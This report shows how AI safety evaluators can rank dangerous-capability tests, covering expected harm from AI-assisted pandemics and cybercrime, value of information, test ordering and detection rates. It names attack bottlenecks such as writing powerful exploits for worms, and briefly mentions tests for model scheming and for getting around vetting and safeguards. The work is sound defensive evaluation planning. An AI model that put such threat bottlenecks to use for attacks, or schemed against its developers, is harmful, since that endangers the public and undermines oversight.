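Safeguards also change the result. The median expert in the earlier survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but at 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Relative to the 0.3% baseline, these safeguards reduce the added harm from 950 expected deaths a year to 100. The figure before safeguards is better for choosing what to test, since a threat can look small only because safeguards are already in place, and developers need test results to know whether to keep them.

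### Cybercrime, where there are records

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic on this scale, so the probabilities above are all judgements. Cybercrime victims, by contrast, reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, more than double the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts forecast these reported losses under two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

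The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. These forecasts rose to $35 billion and $50 billion for 2028, and to $46 billion and $70 billion for 2031. The 2031 forecast is therefore $24 billion, or about 52%, higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. With rapid progress, the experts saw a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more.

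For a frequent harm like cybercrime, an evaluator can multiply present losses by a percentage increase instead of estimating the number of actors and their chances of success. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates worldwide losses at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, using surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and figures on security spending. Earlier estimates ran from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Starting from $500 billion, a 2% increase due to AI would add $10 billion a year, and a 20% increase would add $100 billion.

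A tenfold range is wide, but far narrower than the 200-fold range for epidemics. The records still don't show AI's share of the losses. Lukosiute and colleagues think the data are too patchy to show a gradual AI-driven rise directly, because so many victims never report the crime.

To compare the two threats, an evaluator needs a common unit. Righetti uses a US government value of about $8.75 million per life.

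| Threat and assumptions | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Epidemic, 1.2 points of added risk, 100,000 deaths | 1,200 deaths, or $10.5 billion |
| Epidemic, 1.2 points of added risk, Righetti's 2.5 million deaths | 30,000 deaths, or about $260 billion |
| Cybercrime reported to the FBI, rapid against slow AI progress in 2031 | $24 billion |
| Cybercrime worldwide, if AI raises it by 20% | $100 billion |

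The cybercrime estimate falls between the two epidemic estimates. The rows also measure slightly different things, since the FBI row compares two whole futures and the epidemic rows leave out economic damage. These figures therefore can't show which threat should come first. They do suggest that cybercrime belongs in the comparison, even though no single theft is close to a catastrophe.

### Rare catastrophes and frequent losses

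Suppose, with invented numbers, that one threat carries a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and another causes a steady $10 billion a year in small thefts. Each has an expected harm of $10 billion a year. Many people would still want to address the catastrophic threat first. Insurers and banks can absorb thefts year after year, but a large enough disaster may destroy the institutions that would repair the damage.

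An evaluator can account for risk aversion by raising the damage to a power slightly above one before multiplying by the probability. With damage in billions of dollars and a power of 1.2, the catastrophe scores 0.001 × 10,000^1.2, or about 63, while the thefts score 10^1.2, or about 16, so the catastrophe now counts about four times as much. Evaluators can't determine the right power by measurement, so they should publish the one they use and check whether the ranking changes at 1.1 or 1.3.

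A catastrophe cut-off is a cruder method that counts only single events above a certain size, so the thefts drop out of the ranking. The level matters a great deal. California's law on frontier AI uses $1 billion, while OpenAI's framework starts in the hundreds of billions. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that cybercrime could do $100 billion of extra damage in a year through many small incidents, none of which would reach OpenAI's cut-off. They add that the EU's Code of Practice might still cover this damage, because the code refers to enabling large-scale attacks and doesn't clearly require a single disaster.

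Without a cut-off or any risk aversion, the largest catastrophes can still dominate a ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The median expert put it at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. A tenth of humanity is over 800 million people, so the difference between the two scenarios is more than seven million expected deaths. That is far more than the expected harm from either the epidemic or cybercrime, even if the experts' probabilities were ten times too high. But the estimate covers every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, so an evaluator can't use it to choose which capability to test.

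Records of small losses are also poor evidence about large ones. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, which summarises a July 2026 report by van der Merwe, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. An evaluator who only extended the trend in reported losses would miss an event like that.

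### Choosing within one domain

A team that has settled on cyber attack or biology still has dozens of capabilities to choose from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for choosing among them in cyber attack, based on the resources an attacker needs. The DeepMind researchers drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to pick representative attacks, then divided each attack into stages. They asked experts how much of an attacker's resources each stage takes, and called any stage that takes at least 10% of the total a bottleneck. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for the bottlenecks.

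A hypothetical attack costs $100,000: $5,000 to choose targets, $60,000 to find a way in, $25,000 to move through the network and $10,000 to avoid detection. A model that cuts the cost of choosing targets by 90% saves the attacker $4,500. A model that cuts the cost of finding a way in by only 30% saves $18,000. The evaluator should therefore first test how well the model helps attackers find a way in, even though a test of target selection would produce a more impressive score.

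Cost is a less useful measure when an attacker can't complete a stage however much they spend, as may be true of most amateurs. Murray and colleagues put more weight on the probability of success at each stage, which they think suits more kinds of threat. In the formula, a lower cost mostly increases p, because cheaper attacks attract more attempts, while a better chance of completing a hard stage increases s₁.

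In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) chose to study worms that destroy or lock up data, for three reasons that closely match the formula. Worms are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, and those of this kind have been among the costliest cyber attacks ever, so D is large. Before 2005, when security was weaker, many low-skilled hackers released worms, which suggests that N × p would be large if more people had the ability. Today, one narrow skill seems to hold such hackers back: writing very powerful exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. After a group leaked exploits of this kind from the US National Security Agency in April 2017, attackers used them in two major worms within two months.

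Halstead and Righetti estimate that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such exploits within three months, the first major worm attack would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. Their survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round, and they treat the numbers as order-of-magnitude guides. The case for testing this skill first doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because many other serious attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, need a much broader set of skills, so progress in any one skill adds less danger.

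In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose testing first for AI capabilities that could enable, speed up or simplify work capable of causing a pandemic in people, animals or plants. They argue that testing for every possible biological accident or crime would be impossibly broad, and that acting on the results would hold back too much research. A pandemic also leaves little opportunity to stop the harm once it has begun. To find the relevant capabilities, they start from categories of risky laboratory research that scientists and officials had already agreed on, and ask which AI capabilities could contribute to each. They avoid lists of dangerous organisms because such lists can't keep up with new technology and may give a false sense of security.

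This rule approximates expected harm by relying mainly on D. It works well when capabilities differ far more in their consequences than in their probability, which is plausible in biology, where a pandemic can kill hundreds of thousands of times as many people as a poisoning. Pannu and colleagues also advise against building tests around specific threat scenarios, because they think predicting exactly how attackers will misuse biology is futile. This advice is harder to reconcile with the formula, since N and p have no value until somebody specifies an actor. An evaluator could reasonably use consequence to choose which abilities to test, and consider the actors when judging how worrying a result is.

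### Asking experts to rate the options

Asking experts for ratings takes less work than asking them for probabilities. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded. They rated importance by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25.

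Evaluation topics ranked highly. Forecasting how new capabilities emerge as models grow came first, with a score of 21.25. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations came second with 20.22, and evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion came third with 20.19. Monitoring AI agents came fourth, and cyber evaluations came fifth with 19.13.

The survey is decent evidence that specialists thought dangerous-capability testing deserved more money, since six of the top ten areas concerned it. But it is very weak evidence about which threat to test first, because only three people rated the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topic, and only four rated each of the other two evaluation topics. If one of those three people had scored its importance one point lower, the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topic would have dropped from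 second place to fifth. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, so they may have favoured their own fields.

### When scores put risks in the wrong order

Another problem with multiplying ratings is that a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as important as a rating of 2. Likelihood-and-impact grids have the same weakness. An evaluator rates each risk low, medium or high for likelihood and for impact, and the combination determines its priority. Cohere's safety framework uses ratings of this kind. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has criticised such grids in several papers for putting risks in the wrong order.

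For example, suppose a grid multiplies a likelihood score by a damage score. Likelihood scores 1 below 1%, 2 from 1% to 10%, and 3 above 10%. Damage scores 1 below $1 billion, 2 from $1 billion to $100 billion, and 3 above $100 billion. A 0.9% chance of losing $5 trillion scores 1 × 3 = 3, while a 2% chance of losing $2 billion scores 2 × 2 = 4. The second risk gets the higher priority, even though its expected loss is $40 million and the first risk's is $45 billion, more than a thousand times as much.

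Two risks in the same box can also have very different expected losses. A 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 billion and a 9% chance of losing $90 billion both score 4, although the second has nearly 700 times the expected loss. A grid is particularly prone to these errors with AI threats because the worst outcomes tend to be the least likely, and it ranks risks poorly when a low score on one scale goes with a very high value on the other.

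Few organisations have good enough numbers for anything finer than a grid, which is a fair defence of grids, but they can still use a better one. Murray and colleagues describe a ten-level scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues in which the bands span orders of magnitude. If every band is exactly ten times the one below it, the evaluator can add the two scores instead of multiplying them, because multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. Two risks whose totals differ by at least two points are then always in the right order, as long as the evaluator has put each in the right bands. Risks with closer totals need a proper estimate.

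### Multiplied guesses and linked risks

The formula multiplies several guesses, so their errors can compound. Suppose each of its four factors could be three times too high or too low. The result would be off by a factor of 81 if all the errors pointed the same way, but independent errors would partly cancel, making a typical error closer to a factor of nine. Estimates from Righetti's reviewers, six subject experts and five top forecasters, show this effect. Their typical range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable attackers, two for the yearly risk of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

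*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. US aviation rules can require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight-hours, but AI developers have no comparable record to calculate from. Ranking threats by instinct doesn't remove the uncertainty, though. The evaluator still makes assumptions about actors and damage, and nobody else can check them. Because Halstead and Righetti wrote out the factors, they could show that their respondents roughly agreed on the size of the risk from worms but disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release one. More research on that question might change the estimate.

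Ranking threats by their medians places those with the longest tails too low. An expected value is a mean, and a few enormous outcomes pull the mean well above the median. For example, Righetti's yearly risk of 0.15% and average of 2.5 million deaths multiply to 3,750, but he reports 2,000 expected deaths, probably because 2,000 is the median of his simulations. Fitting a skewed (lognormal) curve to his published range of 146 to 35,000 deaths gives a mean of roughly 9,000.

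The factors may also depend on each other. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that attacks multiply when they become profitable and that defenders spend more when losses mount, so it might be better to ask experts directly about total damage. The commenter is right about the arithmetic, because multiplying averages can give the wrong result when the factors are correlated. Suppose one or nine attempts a year are equally likely, as are success rates of 1% and 9%. Multiplying the averages gives 5 × 5%, or 0.25 successes a year. If nine attempts always come with the 9% rate and one attempt with the 1% rate, the true average is 0.41. If the pairing is reversed because defenders react to more attempts, it is 0.09.

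Evaluators can ask for both kinds of estimate. Righetti's reviewers filled in each factor, saw what the model implied, and then gave an overall judgement that could depart from it. Several adjusted their answers, but the model remained a good approximation. Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones that feed into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for cyber risks and illustrates it with phishing. Such a network can represent attackers who respond to success, and evaluators can update it as evidence arrives, but somebody has to estimate every link, which means more guesses.

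Ranking threats by expected harm still works fairly well when the threats are linked. If a model's programming skill raises both cyber risk and the risk from automated AI research, the two expected harms can still be added together. But the link makes both more likely to go wrong in the same year, which matters to anyone who is risk-averse. It also makes a test of the shared skill more useful than the rank of either threat would suggest.

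### Threats that nobody has quantified

An evaluator who ranks threats by published estimates will tend to treat a missing estimate as zero. The missing estimates tend to be for harms that are harder to analyse. Halstead and Righetti leave out the political effects of cyber attacks because economic damage is easier to analyse, and Lukosiute and colleagues exclude stolen intellectual property and lost trust in online services for similar reasons. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time. A ranking based on these estimates will tend to underrate manipulation of the public most, since much of its harm is political and gradual.

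It is best to give such threats a wide range instead of a blank, and to work backwards from the threats that do have numbers. If people would pay $1 trillion (an invented figure) to avoid the harm from a successfully manipulated national election, AI would have to raise the yearly chance of that event by about one percentage point for the expected harm to match the $10.5 billion from the smaller epidemic estimate. Experts may find it easier to judge whether that increase is plausible than to estimate a probability from scratch. If they can't rule it out, the evaluator has no good reason to put manipulation last.

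## Ranking tests by whether the result would change a decision

Expected harm shows how much a threat matters, but a test only reduces harm if somebody acts differently because of the result. A developer that has already decided to put its strongest safeguards on a model gains little from learning that the model needed them. Value of information is how much an evaluator can expect a test result to improve the decision that follows.

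### What a test is worth

A test lets a developer choose an action after seeing the result, instead of relying only on what it believes now. The value of the test is the expected loss from the best action given current beliefs, minus the expected loss from choosing after the test, averaged over the possible results. If the developer would take the same action whatever the result, the two losses are equal and the test has no value.

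Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked out this method in "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). His example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing exactly what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet Howard calculates that learning the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost. A company that knows the lowest rival bid can control whether it wins the contract, by bidding just below it or declining to bid, which it couldn't do if it knew only its own cost.

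Howard also asked what the company should pay a clairvoyant who could remove the uncertainty completely. No real test can be worth more than that amount, so the company can quickly reject any test that costs more.

### Why the smaller threat can come first

This example uses invented numbers, with amounts in millions of dollars. In it, safeguards prevent the whole loss, and the test catches 80% of crossings of a capability threshold with no false alarms.

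The test for threat A is worth 0 because the developer would buy safeguards whatever the result. There is a 50% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, and the developer has no safeguards, the loss is 1,000. Safeguards cost 100. Without a test, going unprotected has an expected loss of 500, so the developer buys the safeguards. With the test, there is a 40% chance of detecting a crossing, and the developer then buys them too. There is a 60% chance of a clean result, but this includes a 10% chance that the model crossed the threshold and the test missed it. After a clean result, the probability of a crossing is therefore 10/60, or about 17%. Going unprotected would still have an expected loss of about 167, which is more than the price of the safeguards, so the developer buys them anyway.

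For threat B, the probability is 10%, the loss is 500 and the safeguards again cost 100. Without a test, the developer does without safeguards, because going unprotected costs only 50 on average. With the test, there is an 8% chance that the developer detects a crossing and pays 100 for safeguards instead of losing 500. There is a 2% chance that the test misses a crossing and the developer loses 500. The expected cost is 0.08 × 100 + 0.02 × 500 = 18, so the test is worth 50 − 18 = 32.

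Threat A has ten times the expected harm of threat B, so the developer should protect against A first. Because it can do that today without a test, it should test for B first.

Safeguards are worth buying when the probability of a crossing is higher than their cost divided by the loss. That ratio is 10% for A and 20% for B. The test for A would either raise the probability from 50% to 100% or lower it to 17%, so safeguards are worth buying whatever the result. The test for B would either raise the probability from 10% to 100% or lower it to about 2%, so safeguards are worth buying only if the probability rises.

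The same test for threat A would have been valuable when models were weaker and a crossing was less likely:

| Probability that the model has crossed A's threshold | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 100 | 28 | 72 |
| 20% | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| 30% | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The value peaks at 10%, where buying safeguards and going without them look equally good to the developer. At 50%, the developer is most uncertain about the model but already knows it should buy safeguards. Howard made this point in criticizing measures of information that consider only probabilities and ignore consequences.

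The ranking also depends on how accurate the tests are. The test for A has value only if it catches more than about 89% of crossings, because a clean result then brings the probability of a crossing below 10%. It becomes more valuable than the test for B only if both catch about 98%. Few tests of dangerous capabilities are likely to be that reliable, since better elicitation has raised models' scores considerably in the past. False alarms also reduce a test's value. If the test for B wrongly reported a crossing for 20% of safe models, its value would fall from 32 to 14, because the developer would often pay for safeguards it didn't need.

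### When a developer already assumes a crossing

Anthropic is in roughly the position of threat A with known biological weapons. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift, and that it released the model under stronger safeguards. It has taken a similar approach since. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers two versions of one model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for vetted users and has fewer restrictions. Anthropic treats the model as over "CB-1", its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It acknowledges that this is hard to establish with full confidence, but the model is generally more capable than earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" as over the threshold.

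Anthropic had already assumed that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold and had safeguards in place, so a test that could at best rule out CB-1 lost most of its value. Anthropic still ran several automated tests of this kind. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the threshold, as it had assumed. A lower score on one of these tests would probably not have led it to remove the safeguards either.

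OpenAI notes in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. Such a test is useful to a developer that is still deciding whether to add safeguards. Once the developer has added them as a precaution, a high score doesn't change the decision, and a low score matters only if it would persuade the developer to remove them.

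That may be realistic for a small, cheap model, where a crossing is already unlikely. It is also more realistic when safeguards are expensive. If safeguards against threat A cost 300 instead of 100, the dividing line rises to 30%. A clean result leaves a probability of 17%, so it now justifies going without them. Testing lowers the expected cost from 300 to 220, which makes the test worth 80 instead of nothing.

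Safeguards can burden users as well as the developer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had since cut these blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. While the blocks were broad, good evidence that the model was below the threshold would have helped biologists a lot. After the cut, such evidence was less useful, and it became more important to check that the narrower blocks still stopped attackers.

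Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer has bought safeguards against threat A, but there is a 20% chance that they contain a flaw that makes them useless. The flaw adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 500 = 100. If a test that tries to break the safeguards would find 80% of such flaws, and each costs 20 to repair, the test would reduce this loss to 0.16 × 20 + 0.04 × 500 = 23.2. That test is worth about 77, while another test of the model's ability is still worth nothing.

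For CB-1, Anthropic relies on programs that screen conversations as they happen, controls over who gets an exemption, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. An evaluator could test each of these. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the newest pair of models has the same safeguards, and that the company recently expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for Mythos. Testing whether a malicious applicant could get through the vetting may now be more useful than testing whether the model knows enough virology.

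### Testing for the next threshold

Tests for the next threshold also become more useful. A model crosses "CB-2", Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below this threshold, but "with some uncertainty", so better evidence could plausibly change that judgement.

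The evidence was fairly thin. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists gave a median of 2. Of the three chemists, two rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, with an expert in language models helping each biologist. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. This suggests the model made up for much of the microbiologists' lack of specialist knowledge, although the specialists still noticed technical problems that it missed.

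*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2 but criticises the small number of experts. It also finds no new automated test for CB-2 since late May. In one existing test, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and about $50 worth of tokens. The reviewers estimate that the people received two to ten times the resources. If more computing would have raised the model's score, the test was less likely to catch a crossing than it appeared. That reduces the test's value for a threshold that the developer hasn't already assumed the model is over. An evaluator with money to spend on biology would do better to improve these tests than to add more CB-1 questions.

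Tests for the next threshold can also be less useful when a developer has already added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic placed extra restrictions on dual-use biology research with Mythos 5.1 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2, so a positive result would have changed only what Anthropic did beyond those restrictions. Sometimes there is no next threshold to test for. OpenAI's governance framework has no cyber tier above its third, whose wording closely matches the "Critical" level that GPT-6 Astra has already reached. For such a model, the main things left to test are containment and safeguards.

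For automated AI research, a measurement could fall close to the threshold. One of Anthropic's two reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below it was that the company saw no sustained doubling of its rate of AI progress due to AI. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR later estimated the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes Anthropic's decision that the newer Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold. Because the estimate is uncertain and close to 2, a more precise one could matter a great deal. But Anthropic's other reason was that Mythos 5.1 wasn't close to replacing its researchers, so a figure of 2.1 might not have changed the decision by itself.

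### Finding a first crossing at the lowest cost

In the examples above, each threat had its own safeguards. But sometimes crossing any one threshold settles a decision. For instance, a developer might delay a release whichever threshold the model crosses. The evaluator then wants to find one crossed threshold with as few resources as possible, and can stop testing after finding it.

If the threats are independent, the evaluator should divide each test's probability of detecting a crossing by its cost, and start with the highest result. The probability of detection is the chance that the model has crossed multiplied by the chance that the test catches it, so for threat A it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Here are three tests with invented numbers:

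| Test | Probability of detecting a crossing | Cost | Probability divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.3 | 4 | 0.075 |

The best order is second, third, first. The evaluator always runs the second test, which uses 1 unit of resources. It runs the third, which uses 4 units, only if the second finds nothing (probability 0.9). It runs the first, which uses 10 units, only if neither finds anything (probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63). This order uses an average of 1 + 3.6 + 6.3 = 10.9 units. Running the tests from most to least likely to find something gives the order first, third, second, which uses an average of 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 12.35 units.

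In this example the best order happens to run from cheapest to most expensive. If the second test had only a 2% chance of detecting a crossing, it would belong last despite its low price. When no test finds a crossing, which happens 31.5% of the time here, the order saves nothing because the evaluator pays for all three tests, at a total cost of 15.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Computing the Optimal Repair Strategy in a System* (2013) compares neighbouring steps, and the same comparison explains this rule. Suppose two consecutive tests have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and costs c₁ and c₂. Running test 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, and running test 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The first order is cheaper when p₁c₂ > p₂c₁, or equivalently when p₁/c₁ > p₂/c₂. Swapping the two doesn't affect the expected cost of any other test, so the evaluator can save money by swapping any neighbouring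 pair in which the lower ratio comes first, until the whole list is in descending order.

Engineers know this as sequential testing. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) describes a typical case, in which an inspector tests a system's parts one at a time and stops at the first faulty one. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) reports that Mitten, Boothroyd and Kadane discovered the rule independently in the 1960s, and that a parallel rule gives the best order for searching several places for a hidden object. Ünlüyurt's *Sequential testing problem* (2025) gives the version that fits AI thresholds, in which the tests are independent and one positive result is enough to decide the outcome. The rule also holds if exactly one item on the list is positive, as *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) shows for a machine with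 a single fault.

This rule can rank tests differently than the value of information would. If the tests for threats A and B cost the same, the rule puts A first, because its test has a 40% chance of detecting a crossing and B's has an 8% chance. That order is correct if crossing either threshold would lead to the same delay and the developer hasn't already decided to delay. It is wrong if each threat needs its own safeguards and the developer will buy A's whatever the test shows. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the developer would do after a crossing before choosing a rule.

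### Linked abilities and short deadlines

Ranking tests by probability divided by cost gives the best order only when the threats are independent, and AI capabilities are often correlated. Suppose the third test in the table could only find a crossing if the first test would find one too. If the first test finds nothing, the evaluator can skip the third. The best plan is now to run the second test and then the first, at an average cost of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while the order that was best before still costs 10.9.

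There is no equally simple rule for the general case, where results can depend on each other. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is then NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works for long lists. One known method keeps the average cost of testing within four times the lowest possible. For the handful of tests that most teams can run, a computer can compare all the options, but somebody still has to estimate how strongly the capabilities are linked.

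Correlation also means that evaluators choosing a set of tests under a budget can't add up the tests' separate values. A second test for threat B, also with an 80% chance of catching a crossing, would raise the combined chance to 96% if the two tests' misses were independent. The total value would rise from 32 to 38.4, so the second test would add only 6.4. If both tests miss crossings for the same reason, such as poor prompting, the second adds nothing. Information can also be worth more in combination. In Howard's bidding example, learning both the cost and the rival bid was worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

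Testing one threat at a time is also a poor plan when time is scarcer than money. A team that has the model for three weeks can't wait for a two-week test to finish before starting the next. It should run tests side by side where it has the staff, even though some will prove unnecessary. If each capability threshold calls for different safeguards, the team shouldn't stop testing when the model crosses the first one, because crossing a biological threshold is little evidence of whether the developer also needs protection against cyber attack.

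### Results that nobody acts on

The test for threat B is worth 32 only because, in 8% of cases, it detects a crossing and the developer saves 400 by buying safeguards. If there is only a 50% chance that the developer would buy them, the test is worth 16. The developer may also bear only part of the loss. If it bears a tenth, a certain crossing would cost it 50, which is less than the safeguards cost. It would therefore ignore even a perfect test, though acting on the result could greatly benefit the public.

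Outsiders often can't tell whether a test result affected a decision. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. Some results are also too unclear to guide a decision. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with a higher risk tier. But the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive. If evaluators can predict before a test that a high score will be inconclusive, they should fix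 the test first or spend the money elsewhere.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) recommends that, before building an evaluation, its designers specify which decisions depend on it. It also recommends that experts agree on the threshold during the design, because disputes are much more damaging once the results are in. Mowshowitz raises a similar problem with the CB-2 threshold. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below it, but asks what score would have put the model over. An outside team could ask the developer to write down, before testing begins, what it would do after a high score and after a low one. If the answers are the same, the team has a strong reason to test something else, unless the result would help the team's later work or someone other than the developer.

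### Value beyond the current decision

A test may be worth running because it improves later tests. For threat B, each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of catching a crossing adds 4 to the value of a test. A trial run that taught the staff enough to raise that chance from 80% to 90% would add 40 over ten later models with the same numbers. That is more than the test of the current model is worth, and the gain doesn't depend on what the trial run finds.

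Repeating a test also builds a record of how fast models are improving. This is a fair reason to keep running some CB-1 tests whose results can no longer change a release decision, especially as question sets are cheap to run. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, it reported two earlier models' scores on both versions so that readers could compare results over time. But a record is only useful if the test measures something relevant. Anthropic intends to stop using a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA suppliers, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically.

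Test results can also serve as warnings to people who had no part in the evaluation. Confirmation that a model has crossed a threshold might lead legislators to require DNA screening, or hospitals to improve their network security. It could also help other developers, whose models may soon have the same ability with weaker safeguards. An evaluator could in principle add up the result's value for each of these decisions, but nobody knows most of the probabilities. A calculation based only on one developer's release decision leaves these other decisions out. The test for threat A might not affect that developer's decision but could still be the best way to convince a sceptical government.

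This argument is easy to abuse because almost any result might warn somebody about something. An evaluator who relies on it should at least say who needs the warning, what they could do about it, and why they don't already believe it. A public demonstration that a model can break into a hardened network may meet this standard if the owners of similar networks still assume they are safe, but another high score on a virology test that models passed long ago probably doesn't.

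## How difficult a test to run, and when

An evaluator who has chosen a threat still has to decide how hard to make the tests. Easy tests, close to what models can already do, show how fast models are improving, while hard tests, close to the real harmful task, show whether a model has become dangerous. Most teams don't have the resources to cover both well.

### How tests miss a dangerous model

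*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places every AI model on a single scale of danger. Evaluators can't observe a model's true level, so they run tests aimed at different points on the scale and use the highest level that any test detects as their estimate. Tests aimed above the true level never detect anything, and those aimed below it may miss the ability. The test sensitivity, a function r(y), describes how good the tests are around each level y.

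Sensitivity works as a rate. Where it is 2, the tests covering a thin slice of the scale 0.01 wide have about a 2% chance of detecting the ability. For the estimate to come out at y or lower, the tests must miss in every slice between y and the model's true level, T. Multiplying the chances of all those misses gives the distribution of the estimate:

P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T

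The integral is the area under the sensitivity curve between y and T. If sensitivity is a constant r and the model has passed a threshold by a distance d, the chance that the tests detect this is 1 − e^(−rd). With a sensitivity of 2 and a model 0.5 past the threshold, the chance is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. If a gap in testing cuts the sensitivity there to 0.2, the chance falls to about 10%. The model would then have to be 5 past the threshold for the evaluator to have a 63% chance of noticing.

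Bias is the average difference between the estimate and the true level. Tests in this model can miss an ability but can't overstate one, so the estimate is too low on average. (The paper's text calls the bias positive, but its formula subtracts the true level from the average estimate, which gives a negative number.) With constant sensitivity r, the average shortfall settles at 1/r, which is 0.5 when r is 2 and 5 when r is 0.2. Detection lag is the time between an AI model first crossing a threshold and the tests first showing it.

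Bova and colleagues simulated danger on a scale from 0 to 10, rising by 1 each period, with the threshold at 5. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When the tests covered the whole scale evenly, the more sensitive set took 0.5 periods on average to detect that danger had crossed the threshold, and the less sensitive set took 1.5. The less sensitive set had just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether.

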